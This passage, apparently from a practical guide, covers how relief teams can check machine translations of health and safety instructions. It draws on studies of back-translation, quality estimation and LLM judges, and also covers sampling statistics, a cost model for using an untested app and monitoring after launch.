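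#### What doctors did with back-translation and quality estimation

Quality estimation automatically predicts how good a translation is, without a human translation to compare it with. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested it against back-translation in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. They gave 28 sentences from real emergency-department instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, to 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. Three bilingual doctors had already judged each translation and found 13 inadequate.

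The 65 doctors first decided, without help, whether they would give each translation to a patient, and rated their confidence. Then 35 of them saw a back-translation, and the other 30 saw a label from a quality-estimation program, such as "The meaning of the translation is consistent with the source." The researchers' scoring penalized confident wrong answers more than hesitant ones. A doctor who was always right and fully confident would score 100, and one who guessed would score about 0.

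The labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6, a significant improvement. Back-translation left it almost unchanged, at 8.6 against 7.9. Neither group was much better than guessing overall. But back-translation was far better at exposing the dangerous errors, as some of the sentences show:

| Sentence to translate | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality label |
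|---|---|---|
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | 89% | 40% |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | 97% | 80% |
| Avoid ibuprofen and aspirin | 31% | 23% |

The quality labels scored higher overall because they helped doctors accept good translations, but they were weak on risky ones. Of the nine translations that the bilingual doctors thought could do moderate harm or worse, the program gave its best label to two and its worst label to two. Back-translation is more useful for a relief team, since rejecting a good sentence takes a minute of rewording and accepting a bad one can injure somebody. The last row is a reason for caution, though, because most doctors in both groups made the wrong decision about a sentence telling patients what to avoid.

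The study covered one pair of languages and a 2021 quality-estimation program. Newer programs are better, but older evidence suggests they share a weakness. Oksanen cites a test in which a strong quality-estimation model failed to detect removed negations and words swapped for their opposites.

#### Asking questions about the translation

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, ran a similar test with people outside medicine. They asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish whether COVID-19 advice in machine-translated Spanish was safe to give to a neighbour. Each person judged 20 translations, half of them bad, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help:

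| Help | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Suspect words highlighted in the Spanish | 65% |
| A language model's comments on the translation | 69% |
| Back-translation | 72% |
| Table of questions and answers | 77% |

Guessing would give 50%. For the table, a language model wrote questions about the English text and answered each from both the original and the back-translation. The reader looked for answers that differed. This method's lead over back-translation was too small to be statistically reliable, but it is easy to copy without special software. The nurse can ask herself "May people drink from the well?" and "How much water for one sachet?" and answer from the back-translation alone. This makes her look at the "not" and the "one", which she could easily miss when comparing two similar sentences.

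Even with the best help, people got almost a quarter of their decisions wrong, and most groups were better at recognising good translations than bad ones. Back-translation also made people more confident without improving their translations in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), where they wrote messages in English for translation into Czech and Estonian.

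#### Asking another model

A team could also use one language model to check another's translations, but the two were probably trained on similar text. If neither was trained on enough Dinka to translate "fever" correctly, the checking model cannot detect the error in the translation.

Models also tend to let errors through. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested whether more than 50 models could spot ungrammatical sentences in 30 languages. The best scored 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models mostly erred by accepting bad sentences. These results overstate the danger, because linguists had picked the hardest examples they could find and an ungrammatical sentence can still be understood, but a safety check should not be biased towards approval.

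Model judges are also inconsistent across languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o was the most consistent, but its best agreement score was 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 for grades, where 1 would mean the same verdict in every language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 studies that used model judges for multilingual or low-resource work and found that researchers often trusted them too much and relied on a single model. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) advises validating a judge separately for each language, which requires speakers the team doesn't have.

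When asked to compare the English directly with its translation, the small model in Oksanen's study detected only 19% of the planted errors. After training on 17,295 examples with and without errors, it detected 91%, including 98% of missing negations. It was weaker on changed units, at 62%, and most of the alerts Oksanen checked on real Finnish text were false. The training examples came from manuals that people had already translated, and there is little such material in Kanuri.

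The nurse can do the simplest checks by eye, without another model or any knowledge of the language. If she types "1 litre" instead of "one litre", she can usually see whether the digit is still there, although some scripts, such as Burmese, have their own digits. She can also translate "Drink from the well" and compare the result with the translation of her warning not to. If the two are identical, the app has lost the "not". If they differ, either translation could still be wrong.

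### Hour six: two speakers and twenty sentences

By the sixth hour a team can often find two people who know both languages, perhaps a teacher and a radio presenter, or a cousin abroad on the phone. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test collection, is a good model for their work. Two medical experts separately scored each machine translation for accuracy, fluency and completeness. The first also corrected the translation, and the second checked the correction.

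Two bilingual speakers can check translations much better than one. Ki and colleagues had five bilingual people judge which Spanish translations were safe to share, and they agreed only moderately (0.45, where 1 is perfect). Spanish is an easy case, so a team in a flooded town should count a sentence as failed if either speaker objects.

Each speaker should read the translation and say what it tells people to do, as Taira's volunteers did, before seeing the English and comparing the two. Someone who has already read "Do not drink from the well" may not notice that the translation is missing the "not".

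The sentences should contain what is most dangerous to lose. Four of each of these kinds make a set of 20:

| Kind | Example | It fails if the translation means |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Do not drink from the well. | Drink from the well |
| Number and dose | Mix 1 sachet in 1 litre of boiled water. | 1 sachet in 10 litres |
| Condition | Give this medicine only if the child has a fever. | Give this medicine |
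| Place name | The clinic is now at Green Hill School. | The clinic is at a school on a green hill |
| Urgency | You must leave the riverbank before dark. | You may leave the riverbank before dark |

At a minute or two per sentence, this takes each speaker less than an hour. If the app reverses an instruction or changes a dose, the team should stop using it for that kind of sentence unless a speaker reads every translation. If several kinds fail, the team should go back to fixed phrases for everything that families will read or hear. It should test translation of incoming messages separately, with real ones if it has any, because the app is likely to be better at those.

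### What fifty clean sentences prove

A test in which nothing goes wrong is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a tool gets a share *p* of all its sentences wrong. The chance that *n* sentences picked at random contain no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 6%, the chance that all 50 sentences in a random sample are right is about 4.5%. So if all 50 are right, the true rate is probably somewhere between 0% and 6%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that when a random sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the sample size.

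| Random sentences, none wrong | The error rate could still be | Possible errors in 50,000 translations | Chance of catching a tool that is wrong 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 7,500 | 64% |
| 50 | 6% | 3,000 | 92% |
| 300 | 1% | 500 | almost certain |

The figure of 50,000 translations for the Myanmar platform comes from the Xinmin Evening News (新民晚报). Xinhua's figure of 2,850 is more believable, and with that total, up to about 170 translations could contain errors even if 50 sampled translations had none. A single error among the 50 would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 9%.

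The rule works only for sentences drawn at random from what the tool will translate, so it doesn't apply to the 50 Burmese phrases, which the team chose and proofread.

The 20 sentences from hour six are also not a random sample. They contain far more doses and negations than ordinary use, which makes the app look worse than it is, but they are also short, tidy and typed by someone with time to think, which makes it look better. Nobody can say which effect is larger, so the test is useful for rejecting a tool but is a poor basis for approving one. Estimating the real error rate requires sampling what people type once the tool is in use.

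### Field now, use fixed phrases, or wait a day?

In a hypothetical example, a team in a flooded district can give families 1,000 spoken instructions a day for the next three days. Checked phrases cover 600 of each day's instructions, such as the warning about the well. The other 400 are new every day, such as where the clinic has moved.

The untested app gets 85% of sentences right, garbles 10%, and gets 5% wrong in ways that families believe. If two speakers spend a day testing it, the team learns that the app mostly fails on numbers and negations and stops using it for those. Believable errors then fall to 1%, but correct translations also fall to 80%, because the restriction blocks some correct ones.

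A correct instruction counts as +1. A garbled one counts as 0, the same as silence. A wrong instruction that a family follows counts as −w, where w is how many times worse it is than a correct one is good. The untested app is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.05w per sentence, and the tested one 0.80 − 0.01w. These are the totals over three days:

| Option | Mild errors (w = 3) | Serious errors (w = 10) |
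|---|---|---|
| Untested app for everything now | 2,100 | 1,050 |
| Fixed phrases only | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Nothing for a day, then tested app for everything | 1,540 | 1,400 |
| Fixed phrases and untested app for the rest now | 2,640 | 2,220 |
| Fixed phrases now, tested app for the rest from day two | 2,416 | 2,360 |

If the team must choose between the untested app and fixed phrases, the app is better only when w is below 5. Delaying everything for a day is a bad choice in both columns, because it holds back phrases that somebody has already checked. The best options start with fixed phrases at once. Whether to add the app on the first day depends on the new sentences, and waiting for the test is better once w passes about 7.

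The nurse can't measure w, but she can tell that a mistake about where to collect blankets is close to the first column and a mistake about medicine is close to the second. She can use the app for blankets in the morning and wait to use it for medicine until the speakers have finished.

The result is sensitive to the error rate. If the untested app made believable mistakes 10% of the time and was right 80% of the time, it would beat fixed phrases alone only when w was below 2. One reason to spend an hour on a test set is to find out which of these two apps the team has.

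### After launch: day one to day three

From the moment people start using the app, it should save every sentence with its translation, the date, the name of the tool and what the translation was for, but leave out people's names wherever possible. If the app can't do this, staff can take screenshots.

At the end of the first day, someone can number the translations and check a random sample. With 2,000 translations, taking every 40th from a random starting point gives 50, which two speakers can read in about an hour. Each language and each direction needs its own sample, since good translations into Arabic are not evidence of good translations into Dinka. If one nurse sent the same sentence 30 times, it counts once when judging the app, although an error in it would have reached 30 families.

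Software can help the speakers find more errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture. The researchers had each one translated back into Pali and flagged the fifth that lost the most original wording. That fifth contained 67% of the major errors, compared with about 20% expected in a random fifth. They had deliberately filled the collection with risky passages, so the method would do less well on ordinary messages. A team that uses it should keep the flagged sentences separate from the random ones, because mixing them would make the error rate look far too high.

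The log should record the type of each error and whether anybody acted on it. A family given a reversed instruction needs a correction the same day. Families also need a way to report problems, such as a phone number with voicemail or a person at the water point. McElhinney and colleagues advise building on existing complaint channels and treating repeated complaints as a reason to review the whole system, even when its measured performance looks fine.

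Only a team that runs a downloaded model can freeze its version. Other teams can translate the 20 test sentences again each morning, compare the results with the translations the speakers approved, and send any that have changed back to a speaker. Language models sometimes translate the same sentence differently without an update, so some changes will be false alarms, but a speaker can read three or four changed translations in minutes.

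One named person should be able to switch the tool off without asking headquarters, and a second should cover when the first is asleep. McElhinney and colleagues want organisations to decide in advance what they will measure, what result is unacceptable and what happens then. They suggest that people review every output while a problem is open, and that the tool be suspended if nobody fixes the problem in the agreed time. They also recommend continuous monitoring, with formal reviews every three months for riskier tools. In the first week of a disaster, the formal review has to be daily. For example, a team could agree that if one reversed safety instruction reaches the public, no translation goes out unread until a speaker of the language has checked the rest of that day's messages.

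A team that checks 50 random sentences a day will have checked 150 by the end of day three. If none contained a harmful error, the rate of harmful errors is probably below about 2%. That may be good enough for directions to a clinic but is too high for drug doses. The team can then decide whether to extend, restrict or stop each use in each language.

The log will also show which sentences staff type most often. If 40 sentences make up half of all the traffic, two speakers of the language can check and record them in about an hour. After that, half of what families hear will be a recorded phrase that speakers have checked.
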